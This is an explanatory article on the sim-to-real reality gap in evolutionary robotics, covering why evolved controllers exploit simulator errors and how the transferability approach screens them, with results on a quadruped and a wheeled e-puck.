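# Screening simulator-exploiting controllers when transferring evolved repertoires to real robots

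## Why do controllers evolved in simulation fail on real robots?

Evolutionary robotics uses artificial selection to design robots, and especially their controllers, the programs or sets of parameters that drive the motors. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random controllers, scores each one, copies the better scorers with small random changes called mutations, and repeats the scoring and copying for many generations. The score is called fitness, and for a walking robot it is often the distance covered in a fixed time. The algorithm uses only this score, so it works even on robots whose motion is too complicated for an engineer to optimize with equations.

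A typical evolutionary run takes hundreds of thousands of trials, according to Jakobi (1997) in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*. He cited an experiment on a small wheeled robot, the Khepera, in which collision-free navigation took 65 hours to evolve on the real machine (100 generations at 39 minutes each). During runs this long, batteries run down, parts break, and someone has to keep putting the robot back at the start. Most researchers therefore evolve controllers in a physics simulator, a program that calculates in short time steps how a robot's body, joints and surroundings push on each other. But when the winning controller is transferred to the physical robot, it behaves differently than it did in simulation. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap.

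A classical evolutionary algorithm returns only the best controller it found. Some newer ones return a repertoire (also called an archive or map), a collection of controllers that behave differently, each among the best found for its kind of behavior. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) describes how a single run can produce a set of walking gaits. To sort controllers by kind, the researcher chooses a behavior descriptor, a few numbers that summarize what a controller does, such as where the robot ends up or how long each leg touches the ground.

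*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gives a full description of MAP-Elites, a simple algorithm for building a repertoire. MAP-Elites divides the space of descriptors into cells and keeps the best controller found so far, the elite, in each. It starts with a batch of random controllers, then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, mutates its elite, simulates the mutant, and records the mutant's descriptor and fitness. If the cell for that descriptor is empty or holds a controller with a lower score, the algorithm stores the mutant there and discards any previous elite. Some cells may stay empty, because no controller behaves that way or because the search never finds one. The filled cells can hold thousands of gaits, all selected by their scores in simulation.

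### A quadruped that walked well in simulation

How far a simulated score can mislead is clearest on a simple machine. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, built a four-legged robot with eight motorized joints from a Bioloid robotics kit and modeled it in Bullet, a physics library. The controller had two parameters, p₁ and p₂, each between 0 and 1, which set the angle of motor i at time t:

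α(i, t) = (5π/12) · dir(i) · p₁ − (5π/12) · p₂ · sin(2πt − φ(i))

The first term is a fixed posture and the second is a swing around it, so p₁ determines how far the legs splay and p₂ how widely they swing. The factor dir(i) is +1 for the front-right and rear-left legs and −1 for the other two. The phase φ(i) makes each leg's lower joint lag a quarter of a cycle behind the upper one. No joint turns more than 75 degrees either way. Fitness was the distance covered in ten seconds.

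The researchers evolved gaits in simulation ten times and each time tested the best one on the robot. These gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm in reality, a little under a third as far. The loss varied widely between gaits, and the standard deviation of distance rose from 55 mm in simulation to 425 mm on the robot, more than the average real distance. The robot could walk much farther with the right gaits, but those selected in simulation were mostly wrong for it. The best gaits possible on the robot covered about 1,500 mm, roughly as far as the best gaits possible in the simulator.

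### Where the simulated physics goes wrong

Mouret and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to contact between the legs and the floor. A leg drives a robot forward only as far as its foot grips, and grip is hard to compute. Real feet stick, slip and lift off again, materials deform under load, and friction varies with speed. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, that simulators have to be fast, so they replace these effects with idealized point contacts, simplified friction laws, or springs and dampers. The quadruped's simulator could not reproduce slippage precisely enough, so a gait that depended on subtler contact than a firmly planted foot would go differently on the real floor.

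A gait's stability also affects how well it transfers. In a slow, static gait the robot is balanced nearly all the time, so a small error in friction makes it lose only a little distance. In a dynamic gait the robot spends much of its time in unstable states, where the same error can grow until the robot lands in a different position, which changes every later step. It is less clear whether sensors help. Jakobi argued that controllers which constantly correct themselves tolerate an inaccurate simulator better, while *Physical AI* (2026), a recent survey, warns that any mismatch grows once a controller acts on the results of its own actions. These can both be true, because feedback can either correct an error or build on it. The quadruped had no feedback, since its joint angles depended only on the clock.

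Simulators can also produce events that have no counterpart in nature. Mouret and colleagues report that in many simulators robots jump unrealistically when they hit the ground. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, describes one way this can happen. Nick Cheney and colleagues were evolving the bodies of soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Over the generations, the creatures shrank to only a few cells, and the time steps became long enough for their lowest cells to sink into the ground before the program registered a collision. The program then pushed the cells back out, and this force, which required no effort from the creature, made it vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, added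 damping at the ground and changed the calculation of the time step.

The same collection has older cases from Karl Sims, who evolved virtual swimmers and jumpers in the 1990s. His simulator used Euler's method, a crude form of numerical integration that was adequate for ordinary motion but accumulated errors when parts moved fast. Swimmers evolved that twitched small body parts rapidly and shot through the water. Some jumpers knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. *20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) reports that simulated legged robots commonly "explode", breaking the constraints that hold their joints together, because this sends the main body off at high speed.

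### Why selection favors the errors

A simulator exploit is a controller whose high simulated score depends on something the simulator models wrongly. A gait can also fail on the robot through ordinary inaccuracy, without owing its score to a flaw. But exploits turn up far more often than bad luck would produce them, and the reason lies in selection itself. Write f_sim(x) for the distance that controller x covers in simulation, f_real(x) for its distance on the robot, and e(x) for the simulator's error:

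f_sim(x) = f_real(x) + e(x)

The algorithm selects controllers only by their simulated score, which is the real score plus the simulator's error, e(x). Suppose that this error is small for most controllers and as often negative as positive. A randomly chosen controller would then transfer tolerably. But the algorithm returns the top scorer out of thousands, and a controller can reach the top either by walking well or by having a large positive error. Controllers that the simulator underrates drop out of the population early, so their errors never offset the positive ones. Mutation adds to the effect. If a gait gains a few centimeters because a foot rebounds too hard in simulation, some of its mutants will rebound harder still, and selection keeps those, so the error grows over generations just as a real improvement would.

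Engineers mostly avoid this problem because, as Mouret and colleagues remark, they have a feel for what their simulation tools get wrong and avoid designs that rely on it. An evolutionary algorithm lacks this knowledge unless somebody supplies it. Controllers can even evolve to exploit noise added as a precaution. Jakobi recounts earlier experiments in which he and his colleagues made the simulator noisier than the real robot, and the controllers that evolved used the extra noise. They scored reliably in simulation but failed badly on the robot.

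The problem affects more than one algorithm. A release from IRIDIA, a laboratory at the Université libre de Bruxelles, describes a comparison of the most popular methods for evolving neural-network controllers for robot swarms. Most of the methods did well in simulation, but on real robots the differences between them practically vanished, and the controllers from every method performed unsatisfactorily. Exploits also occur in robot navigation research outside evolutionary robotics. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) mentions policies that take shortcuts through simulated space that should have been impassable.

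In a repertoire, the same competition happens in every cell. An exploit only has to outperform the cell's current occupant, and MAP-Elites then discards that occupant, which may have been a sound gait. The stored descriptor also comes from the simulator, so a controller filed under "ends half a meter to the left" may take the real robot somewhere else, making it useless for that purpose even if it walks smoothly.

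### Two maps of the same search space

The quadruped's controller had only two parameters, p₁ and p₂, so Mouret, Koos and Doncieux could survey the whole search space, which would be infeasible for a larger controller. They ran about 5,500 ten-second trials on the physical robot at different parameter settings, about fifteen hours of walking in total. They tracked the robot's movement by motion capture and interpolated between the trials. They also ran 5,500 simulations. This gave them two fitness landscapes, one real and one simulated, in which height represents the distance a controller covers. To their knowledge, nobody had seen such a landscape for a real robot alongside its simulated counterpart before.

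The simulated landscape had four main peaks, one of them the global optimum. The real landscape was noisier but simpler, and appeared to have only one important peak. Both had a large region of poor gaits, but their regions of good gaits overlapped only in a small zone around a single peak. In one corner of the map, gaits that scored high in simulation barely worked on the robot, so a search that climbed the peak there would fail however well the algorithm performed.

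The zone of agreement was small, but it contained many controllers that covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality, about as good as hand-tuned gaits. The simulated and real movements of gaits from this zone also looked alike. The simulator was therefore reliable for some good gaits and badly wrong about others, which the single figure of 411 mm does not show.

Older remedies for the reality gap mostly tried to avoid the simulator or improve it. Evolving on the real robot removes the gap but takes hours and breaks parts, as the Khepera experiment illustrates. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, uses data from the robot to improve the simulator automatically. This can reduce the error, but Mouret and colleagues doubt that such a method would ever discover fluid dynamics, for example, inside a program built for rigid bodies.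 Jakobi instead accepted a crude simulator. He modeled only the few interactions that the task required, varied everything else at random from one trial to the next so that no controller could rely on it, and varied the modeled part slightly so that controllers had to tolerate its errors. He called this an envelope of noise. With two look-up tables and about 300 lines of code, he evolved a Khepera controller that remembered on which side a light had shone and turned that way at a junction. It is difficult to choose what to vary and by how much. Controllers can still exploit the simulator if there is too little variation, and nothing evolves if there is too much. For legged locomotion, it is hard to say where the noise should go.

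Better physics software has not solved the problem either. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis tried three physics engines (ODE, Bullet and Dart) over the years and found no notable gain in accuracy. An evolutionary run may also call the simulator millions of times, which limits how much computation can go into making each simulation realistic.

The two landscapes suggest an easier approach than repairing the simulator. If the simulator is already accurate for some controllers that are good enough for the task, it is enough to identify those controllers and choose among them. This can require much less knowledge than modeling the physics correctly. For example, if a robot leaps off the ground on impact in simulation, a simple threshold on its body height would reject the controller without a better model of contact.

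The hypothesis depends on there being a region where simulator and robot agree and that contains useful controllers, but the full survey demonstrated such a region only for one robot with a two-parameter gait. If every good solution to a task depends on slipping or bouncing, there will be no suitable controller to select. Selection may also pass over gaits that would be excellent on the robot but that the simulator gets wrong. A full survey is infeasible for a controller with dozens of parameters, so the boundary of the trustworthy region has to be estimated from a small number of transfer tests, each a single run of a simulated controller on the physical robot.

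## How does the transferability approach score a controller?

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, who also surveyed the quadruped's search space, turned the idea of a partly trustworthy simulator into an algorithm, described in full in *The Transferability Approach* (2013). The algorithm uses a transferability function, which Mouret and colleagues define as taking a description of any controller in the search space and returning a score for how well the simulator matches reality for that controller. The algorithm learns an approximation of this function from about ten transfer tests during evolution. It was designed to return a single controller, but *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* applies the same kind of score to a whole repertoire.

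One generation goes as follows:

1. The simulator runs every controller in the population and returns its fitness.
2. The program summarizes each simulated run in a behavior descriptor of three numbers.
3. From these numbers, a surrogate model (a cheap statistical stand-in for a costly measurement) predicts each controller's disparity, the distance between its simulated and its real behavior. Low disparity means high transferability.
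4. If some controller behaves differently enough from all those tested so far, the researchers run one such controller on the physical robot. They run at most one test per generation, and in most generations none.
5. The surrogate takes in the newly measured disparity, which changes its later predictions.
6. The algorithm selects the controllers that will produce the next generation.

Only the fourth step needs the robot.

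### Measuring disparity

After a transfer test, the researchers compare the simulated and the real run at 200 moments. Let sₖ be the simulated robot's distance from its starting point at moment k, rₖ the real robot's distance, and s̄ and r̄ the averages of the two series. The disparity of controller c is

D(c) = Σₖ (sₖ − rₖ)² / (s̄ · r̄), with k running from 1 to 200

Squaring the differences makes one large divergence count for more than several small ones. Dividing by the two averages removes the units, so a long walk does not score worse than a short one just because its distances are larger. The division also penalizes a robot that hardly moves, because r̄ is then close to zero and the result becomes very large.

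Suppose the simulated and real robots both walk straight away from the start at a steady pace, but the real one is slower. The disparity is about 1 if the real robot is 6 percent slower, about 3 if it is 10 percent slower, and about 350 if it walks at a third of the simulated speed. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux treated a controller as transferable if its disparity was below 1, so the formula as printed is strict. The formula also adds up the samples instead of averaging them, so recording twice as often would roughly double every disparity. Each new robot or sampling rate therefore needs its own threshold.

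The formula compares distances from the start and ignores direction. If the simulated robot curves to the left and the real one curves equally far to the right, their disparity is zero. This does little harm in a task that rewards only distance, but it would matter for a controller meant to reach a particular place.

*Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013) applies the approach with a different measure. A damaged six-legged robot had to find gaits that a simulation of its intact body still predicted correctly. The measure was the absolute difference between the forward distance predicted in simulation and the real one, which the robot could estimate with its own camera. This needs no motion capture, but a gait that departs from the simulation in two ways will still look accurate if it happens to cover the predicted distance.

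Mouret and colleagues used their survey of the quadruped to check how much the choice of measure matters. They drew one transferability map from the difference in distance covered and another from the squared differences between the robot's three-dimensional trajectories. Both maps marked the corner where simulated gaits scored high but barely worked on the robot as untransferable, and much of the other high-scoring region as transferable. The broad pattern did not depend on the exact measure, at least on this robot.

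### Predicting disparity from the simulated gait

The surrogate must predict disparity for controllers that have never run on the robot, so its inputs must be available without a robot trial. The simulated behavior is a better input than the controller's parameters, and the simulator has already produced it. Mouret and colleagues advise against using the parameters for most robots, because a small change in them can alter the behavior completely, and because some controllers, such as neural networks of varying structure, do not reduce to a fixed list of numbers. The surrogate then estimates how far off the simulator is likely to be, based on how the gait looks in simulation.

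For the quadruped, three features describe the gait: the distance covered, the average height of the robot's center, and its heading at the end of the run. These features are crude, though the average height can expose unrealistic jumps. The surrogate makes the same prediction for two gaits that match in all three features, even if one grips the floor firmly and the other depends on a slip that the simulator models incorrectly. The six-legged robot had a far more detailed descriptor, which recorded which legs touched the ground at every time step. This descriptor required a different regression method, a support vector machine, which works better with many inputs.

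The quadruped's surrogate uses inverse distance weighting, a method that Donald Shepard published in 1968 for filling in the gaps between data points on computer-drawn maps. The predicted disparity of an untested controller c is a weighted average of the disparities measured so far, in which tested controllers with similar behavior get more weight:

D̂(c) = Σᵢ wᵢ · D(cᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / δᵢ²

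Here cᵢ is the i-th tested controller and δᵢ is the distance between its descriptor and that of c. The power of 2 means a tested controller twice as far away counts a quarter as much. Since the three features have different units, their scaling determines how much each contributes to the distance.

Suppose that the robot has tried two gaits. One transferred well, with a disparity of 0.1, and the other transferred badly, with a disparity of 5. A new candidate lies 0.1 from the good gait and 0.5 from the bad one. The weights are 1/0.1² = 100 and 1/0.5² = 4, so the prediction is

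(100 × 0.1 + 4 × 5) / (100 + 4) = 30/104 ≈ 0.29

This is below the threshold of 1, so the candidate counts as transferable. If the distances are swapped, the good gait gets the weight of 4 and the bad one the weight of 100, and the prediction rises to 500.4/104, or 4.81. With these two measurements, a candidate passes if its distance from the good gait is less than about half its distance from the bad one.

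Only the ratio of the distances affects this result. A candidate ten times as far from both gaits, at distances of 1 and 5, would again get 0.29, although it hardly resembles anything the robot has tried. For a candidate very far from all the tests, the weights become nearly equal and the prediction approaches the plain average of the measurements, here 2.55. The formula doesn't estimate how uncertain such a prediction is, but a Gaussian process, which later methods use, does.

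The predictions also always lie between the smallest and largest measured disparities, because the weights are all positive and add up to 1 after the division. If three tests at increasing speeds gave disparities of 1, 2 and 3, the prediction for a still faster gait would be at most 3, however steep the trend. This does no harm as long as the algorithm only compares predictions with the threshold and the data contain values on both sides of it. Early in a run, though, the measured values may all fall on one side. If the first few tests all come out below 1, every controller in the population passes, including one that flies across the floor because of a fault in the collision code. If they all come out above 1, no controller passes until the algorithm tests one that transfers.

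Another weakness is that, at a tested controller's descriptor, the surrogate predicts exactly the disparity measured there. The real quadruped's fitness landscape was noisy, so a lucky or unlucky trial can distort its predictions for all the neighboring gaits.

### Selecting on three objectives

The algorithm now has a simulated fitness and a predicted disparity for every controller. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux kept these as separate objectives and added a third. Combining fitness and disparity into one number would require deciding how many millimeters of walking are worth one unit of disparity. The algorithm maximizes fitness, minimizes predicted disparity, and maximizes the distance between a controller's behavior and the behaviors already tested on the robot.

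The distance objective is meant to supply the surrogate with new data. Predicted disparity is lowest near gaits that have already transferred well, so without this objective the population could gather around the first success, leaving the surrogate with no data on the rest of the space. Rewarding unfamiliar behavior keeps some controllers away from the tested ones, and these qualify for the next transfer test. Since the population is also moving toward higher fitness, the tests tend to cover gaits that might be useful. Mouret and colleagues prefer this to running all the tests before evolution begins, when nobody yet knows which region will matter.

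To compare controllers on several objectives at once, the algorithm uses Pareto dominance. One controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Consider fitness and disparity alone, and three gaits:

| Gait | Simulated distance | Predicted disparity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 mm | 4.81 |
| B | 1,100 mm | 0.29 |
| C | 1,000 mm | 0.60 |

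B dominates C because it goes farther and has lower disparity. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A goes farther but B has lower disparity. The controllers that no other controller dominates form the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs. When distance from the tested gaits is added as an objective, C may also belong to the front if it behaves less like those gaits than B does.

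The researchers selected controllers with NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm for problems with several objectives. NSGA-II sorts the controllers into successive fronts and fills the next population from the best front downward. When only part of a front fits, it first selects controllers from the less crowded regions of that front, which keeps the trade-offs varied. The quadruped's population had 40 controllers.

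Mouret and colleagues write that the real aim is to maximize fitness under the constraint that the controller transfers, and that treating disparity as an objective is a soft way of imposing this constraint. A soft constraint is useful here because the surrogate starts with very little data. A gait predicted to transfer poorly stays in the population if it is fast enough, and a later test of a similar gait may raise its predicted transferability. A strict cutoff from the beginning would have removed it based on one or two trials.

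Two thresholds still have to be set by hand, one of which sets how unfamiliar a behavior must be before it is tested on the robot. If this threshold is too low, the algorithm uses up its tests on near-duplicates, and if it is too high, testing stops while large parts of the space are still unknown. A controller that closely resembles a tested one will never trigger its own test, even if it works by a different mechanism. It is unclear how much the choice of test candidates matters. On the six-legged robot, Koos, Cully and Mouret picked a controller at random from the population every 40 generations, and the other rules they tried in preliminary experiments brought no significant improvement.

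The other threshold, a disparity of 1, applies after the run ends. The Pareto front then holds controllers ranging from fast but doubtful to slow but dependable. The final controller is the one with the highest simulated fitness among those with a predicted disparity below 1. Distance from earlier tests is no longer considered. In the table, the final controller is B.

The surrogate makes errors, as the simulator does, and the final choice of controller favors fast gaits whose disparity the surrogate underestimates. Running the chosen controller on the robot reveals such an error but does not correct it. For the six-legged robot, the researchers therefore compared all the controllers that had run on the robot, including the final choice, and kept the one that had gone farthest in those runs.

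### Why not predict real fitness?

Mouret and colleagues give two reasons for predicting transferability instead of real fitness, even though every transfer test also measures how far the real robot walks. First, a model of real fitness built from a handful of trials will be wrong in places, and an evolutionary algorithm will exploit its errors as it exploited the simulator's. Second, real fitness is harder to learn than transferability. They argue that using a controller's parameters to predict how far the robot walks amounts to building a simulator from scratch, and no learning method will discover the mechanics of jointed bodies from a few recorded walks. Recognizing an untransferable gait may take only a simple rule, such as a limit on how fast the legs oscillate.

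Their own experiment partly supports them. With a similarly small number of robot trials, two surrogate models of real fitness led to better gaits than simulation alone, but not significantly better than evolving directly on the robot. The transferability approach did better than all of these.

However, the argument about exploitable errors applies to both kinds of model, since a disparity surrogate built from ten trials is also wrong in places. The argument about difficulty holds for a model that takes only the controller's parameters as input. But the disparity surrogate uses the simulated behavior, for which the simulator has already computed the mechanics, and a model of real fitness could use the same inputs.

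Rai, Antonova and colleagues (2018), in *Using Simulation to Improve Sample-Efficiency of Bayesian Optimization for Bipedal Robots*, built a model of this kind for ATRIAS, a 64 kg two-legged robot that walks in a circle around a boom. They simulated each controller for a few seconds and scored the result on four features taken from studies of human walking: whether the swinging foot clears the ground, whether the body stays at the same height, whether the trunk keeps the same lean, and how fast the robot moves. Their model predicted real performance directly, assuming that controllers with similar simulated scores would perform similarly on the robot. After each trial, they used the model to choose the next controller to test.

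About 27.5 percent of randomly chosen settings for a five-parameter controller produced walking in simulation, but only 10 percent did on the robot. The method still found a walking controller within three robot trials in all five runs. When the same kind of model compared controllers by their raw parameters instead, it succeeded in three of five runs within ten trials and in four within twenty. With nine parameters, the simulation-based version succeeded within five trials in all three runs, while the raw-parameter version failed in all three within ten. When a neural network learned to summarize the simulations, replacing the hand-picked features, the method found walking controllers within six trials in all five runs.

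These results suggest that the model's inputs matter more than whether it predicts fitness or disparity. The comparison is indirect, though, because the ATRIAS study did not test a disparity surrogate on the same task. Experts had also designed its controllers, which used feedback to keep the robot upright, and a run counted as successful if the robot walked without falling.

One can also predict the simulator's error and subtract it. If the simulated distance is 1,200 mm and the model predicts an overestimate of 300 mm, the corrected prediction is 900 mm. In related work, Rai and colleagues added a second model that learned the signed difference between simulated and real features, and used it to judge which controllers were alike. They tested it on a 50-parameter controller, using an accurate simulator in place of the robot and a much cruder one to supply the features. Every run with the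 extra model found a walking controller within 35 trials, while about 90 percent of runs without it had found one after 50. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) measures how well a given controller performs by pairing each of a small number of real trials with a simulation of the same task. It estimates the simulator's bias from the pairs and corrects a much larger set of simulated results. This gives tighter bounds on real performance than the real trials alone if the simulator predicts real outcomes well enough.

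With ten trials, a screen is probably easier to learn than a correction, because it only has to put each controller on the correct side of a threshold, while a correction has to get the size of the error right. This is the best reason for preferring disparity. However, disparity has no sign. A gait that covers 900 mm in simulation and 1,400 mm on the robot, both at a steady pace, has a disparity above 50, so the algorithm rejects it along with the exploits.

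## How well did the transferability score work in physical tests?

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tested the approach on a small wheeled robot in a maze and on the four-legged walker. In both experiments, the selected controllers behaved much as they had in simulation, and each run needed only about six to eleven transfer tests. It is less clear how much the learned disparity score contributed to this success, because both tasks were small and a simpler screen might have worked nearly as well on the walker.

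### A wheeled robot in a T-shaped maze

The researchers modeled the maze task on Jakobi's experiment with a light and a junction. They used an e-puck, a two-wheeled robot a few centimeters across, and simulated it in Fastsim, which Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis describe as a fast two-dimensional kinematic simulator. A kinematic simulator calculates a robot's path from its wheel speeds and ignores forces.

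The transferability approach produced a controller that worked on the real robot in all ten runs, with about six transfer tests per run. Evolution in simulation alone and a noise-based method modeled on Jakobi's each succeeded in three runs out of ten. If the choice of method made no difference, a split at least as uneven as ten against three would occur about three times in a thousand, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Ten runs are too few to show that the approach always works, because a method that failed a quarter of the time would still succeed in all ten runs about one time in eighteen.

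The order was reversed when the researchers tested the controllers on 180 simulated variants of the task. The noise-based controllers solved 83 percent of the variants and the transferable ones 19 percent. If the real e-puck had been like these variants, about eight of the ten noise-based controllers should have worked on it, and only about two of the transferable ones. The real robot must therefore have differed from the simulation in some way that the variants did not cover.

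The transferable controllers had the opposite weakness. The algorithm had selected them because simulation and reality agreed for one robot in one maze, and their 19 percent suggests that many would fail if the sensors or surroundings changed. Mouret and colleagues suggest addressing this problem with the same algorithm. Testing the controller in many situations would replace the robot trial as the slow, reliable evaluation, and testing it in only a few would be the fast, partly reliable one. They report promising early results.

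Koos, Mouret and Doncieux had to guess some details of Jakobi's method, which had worked on his own robot, so their comparison does not test it fairly. Better-chosen noise might have improved its results in the maze, though finding it could have taken many attempts.

The maze test also provides little evidence about exploits of bad physics. The reality gap there came mainly from the sensors. For example, a controller that turns when a sensor reading passes a certain level will turn too early or too late if the real sensor gives different readings. Selection can exploit sensor errors too, but Fastsim, unlike the quadruped's simulator, has no contact forces, so no controller could benefit from a foot that rebounds too hard or a collision that throws the robot forward.

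### The quadruped

*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* gives the cost of the quadruped experiment as 11 tests on the robot and 200,000 simulations. Eleven tests of ten seconds are less than two minutes of walking. The average distances were as follows, with the best result of the transferability approach on a separate line:

| Method | Distance in simulation | Distance on the robot |
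|---|---|---|
| Simulation only, average | 1,294 mm | 411 mm |
| Diversity control, average | 1,379 mm | 385 mm |
| Transferability approach, average | 906 mm | 848 mm |
| Transferability approach, best | 1,132 mm | 1,099 mm |

On average, gaits found using the transferability score traveled nearly 400 mm less in simulation than gaits found using simulation alone, but more than 400 mm farther on the real robot. They covered 94 percent of their simulated distance on the robot, compared with 32 percent for gaits from simulation alone. The 6 percent loss is about what the selection rule allows, because a steady gait that is 6 percent slower on the robot has a disparity of about 1, the threshold for counting as transferable.

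The best gaits on this robot covered about 1,500 mm, and the average selected gait covered a little over half of that. This was slightly below the 900 mm threshold for gaits comparable to hand-tuned ones. Mouret and colleagues stress that the algorithm did not find the optimum in simulation or in reality.

Later papers can make the result look better than it was. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* reports that the approach produced a gait that walked 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality, which is close to the approach's best result and well above its average. For evolution in simulation alone, the same passage gives averages over ten runs, 1.29 m in simulation and 0.41 m in reality. Comparing the two real distances suggests that the approach made the robot walk 2.7 times as far, but comparing the averages gives 2.1 times.

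Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis recall a difference of less than 10 percent between simulated and real fitness with the transferability approach, against more than 100 percent for the best gait from simulation alone. The averages in the table agree with both figures, since dividing the difference by the real distance gives 7 percent with the transferability approach and 215 percent for the gait from simulation alone. But individual runs could still have large errors, because a gait that walked 200 mm farther than in simulation and another that fell 200 mm short would cancel out in the averages.

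### Simpler ways to use the robot

The most direct alternative to learning transferability is to evolve the gait on the robot itself. Mouret and colleagues did this with a population of four gaits over five generations, which took 20 robot tests, compared with eleven for the transferability approach. They report that the transferability approach gave the longest real distances of all the methods (p ≤ 0.006). In the full account by Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, however, the statistical evidence for an advantage over evolution on the robot is weak. This more cautious reading is safer, because each method had only about ten runs and the trials were noisy.

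Evolution on the robot may have done so well because the controller had only two parameters, and many of their settings gave good gaits. If one setting in ten made the robot walk well, for example, 20 random trials would include at least one good gait 88 percent of the time, without evolution or a simulator. A controller with dozens of parameters would probably have a much smaller share of good settings, and 20 random trials would usually find none. A simulator therefore has relatively little to offer on the quadruped task, and a narrow lead there does not rule out a wide one on harder robots.

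Another option is to evolve in simulation, transfer the best gait and then improve it on the robot. The researchers tried this with ten steps of stochastic gradient descent, which changes the parameters slightly at each step in a direction that seems to improve the result. The robot walked significantly farther with the improved gaits than with the unimproved ones, but this method still did much worse than the transferability approach. Judging by the two fitness landscapes, this may be because evolution in simulation often ends on a peak that does not exist on the robot, so the local search has to cross a wide area of poor gaits in small steps to reach the real peak.

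One of the team's two surrogate models of real fitness used Kriging, another name for Gaussian process regression. The later methods that correct repertoires also use Gaussian processes but start from the simulator's predictions.

An even simpler screen would be to evolve ten gaits in simulation, run each once on the robot and keep the one that goes farthest. The published averages show that this would have done fairly well. The ten gaits evolved in simulation alone covered 411 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 425 mm. Since distances cannot be negative, at least one gait must have covered about 800 mm or more to produce that average and spread. Ten robot tests would therefore have found a gait nearly as good as the average gait from the transferability approach, which used eleven tests.

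This screen works only if at least one of the simulated winners transfers. It was somewhat lucky that the ten simulated runs did not all end on the same misleading peak. A more thorough search of the simulator might have removed this useful variety, and the diversity control gives some reason to think so.

### Was it only the diversity?

The transferability approach penalizes predicted disparity and also rewards unfamiliar behavior. Rewarding unfamiliar behavior often improves an evolutionary search by itself, because it keeps the population from settling too early on one kind of solution. The better gaits on the real robot might therefore be due entirely to this reward, rather than to the disparity score.

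To check this, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux ran a control experiment that rewarded diversity but not transferability. Compared with gaits from simulation alone, the resulting gaits averaged 85 mm more in simulation (1,379 mm) but 26 mm less on the robot (385 mm). No run produced a gait that was both efficient and transferable.

The drop of 26 mm means little by itself because the real distances varied widely. More importantly, the extra 85 mm in simulation brought no improvement on the robot. A stronger search can raise the simulated score by finding larger simulator errors. The control therefore rules out diversity alone as the explanation and makes it less likely that a longer simulation run or a better optimizer would close the gap.

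The number of simulations was not the bottleneck. The researchers had mapped the whole two-parameter space with 5,500 simulations, and a run of the transferability approach used about 36 times as many.

### How accurate was the surrogate?

The distances measured on the robot test the whole method at once. Testing the surrogate separately requires the true disparity of many controllers it has not seen, which would take far more robot trials than a normal run. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux therefore replaced the robot with a second, more accurate simulator. They could then compare the surrogate's predicted disparity with the disparity between the two simulators.

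The correlation between predicted and true disparity was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect, and the normalized error was 0.43, where 0 would be perfect. A straight-line fit to the predictions therefore accounts for about 58 percent of the variation in disparity. This is respectable for a weighted average of about ten measurements, but predictions for individual gaits could still be far off.

The surrogate also underestimated high disparities, as one would expect from a weighted average. Most of these errors don't affect screening. For example, if a gait has a disparity of 350 and the surrogate predicts 20, the gait still fails the threshold of 1. The screen may therefore help with the crudest exploits, such as simulated robots that explode or leap off the ground, which Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis consider easy to dismiss.

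Underestimating a gait's disparity is dangerous when the true value is above the threshold of 1 and the prediction is below it. For example, a gait with a true disparity of 4 and a predicted disparity of 0.8 passes the screen. The correlation and the normalized error don't show how often this happens, because both summarize the whole range of disparities, while the decision depends on accuracy around the threshold. The share of accepted gaits whose true disparity is above the threshold would be more useful to someone about to run the robot. The small average loss on the real quadruped suggests that serious mistakes of this kind were uncommon among the final gaits.

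Transfer to a second simulator is also easier to predict than transfer to a robot. Simulators can repeat a gait with exactly the same result, whereas the real quadruped's distances were noisy. Two simulators may also contain the same error. If both treat the legs as perfectly rigid, a gait that depends on rigid legs will show no disparity between them but will still fail on the robot. The surrogate's accuracy on the real quadruped was probably lower than these figures.

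### Which parts of the method matter

Mouret and colleagues call several of their choices arbitrary and write that both the type of surrogate and the rule for updating it need more study. Researchers usually study such choices with ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a method and leave the rest alone. Ablations here would vary the distance measure, the rule for choosing transfer tests and the diversity objective, but these parts are difficult to separate because they depend on each other.

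The effect of the distance measure between behaviors is the hardest to isolate because the algorithm uses it in several places. It determines how much each tested gait counts in a prediction, how much reward a gait receives for being unfamiliar, and whether a gait is different enough to be tested on the robot. If a new distance measure improves the results, the cause may be better predictions or better-chosen tests. Finding out which would require changing the measure in one place at a time.

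Experimenters also have to choose how to measure the disparity between simulation and reality after a robot test. Besides the distance covered and the path of the robot's center, Mouret and colleagues mention the angle of every joint over time and the contacts between legs and ground. More detailed measures catch more mismatches, but they can also reject a useful gait over a difference that doesn't matter for the task. The authors conclude that the best measure depends heavily on the task and the simulator.

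The two accounts of the quadruped experiment give different rules for choosing which gaits to test. In the full version, a gait qualifies if it is far enough from everything the robot has already tried. In the short account, every 20 generations the robot tries the gait that differs most from the rest of the population, which gives 10 tests over 200 generations. This fixed schedule makes the number of tests predictable, but the chosen gait may resemble one the robot tested earlier, and then the test adds little. A distance threshold prevents this, but makes the number of tests harder to predict.

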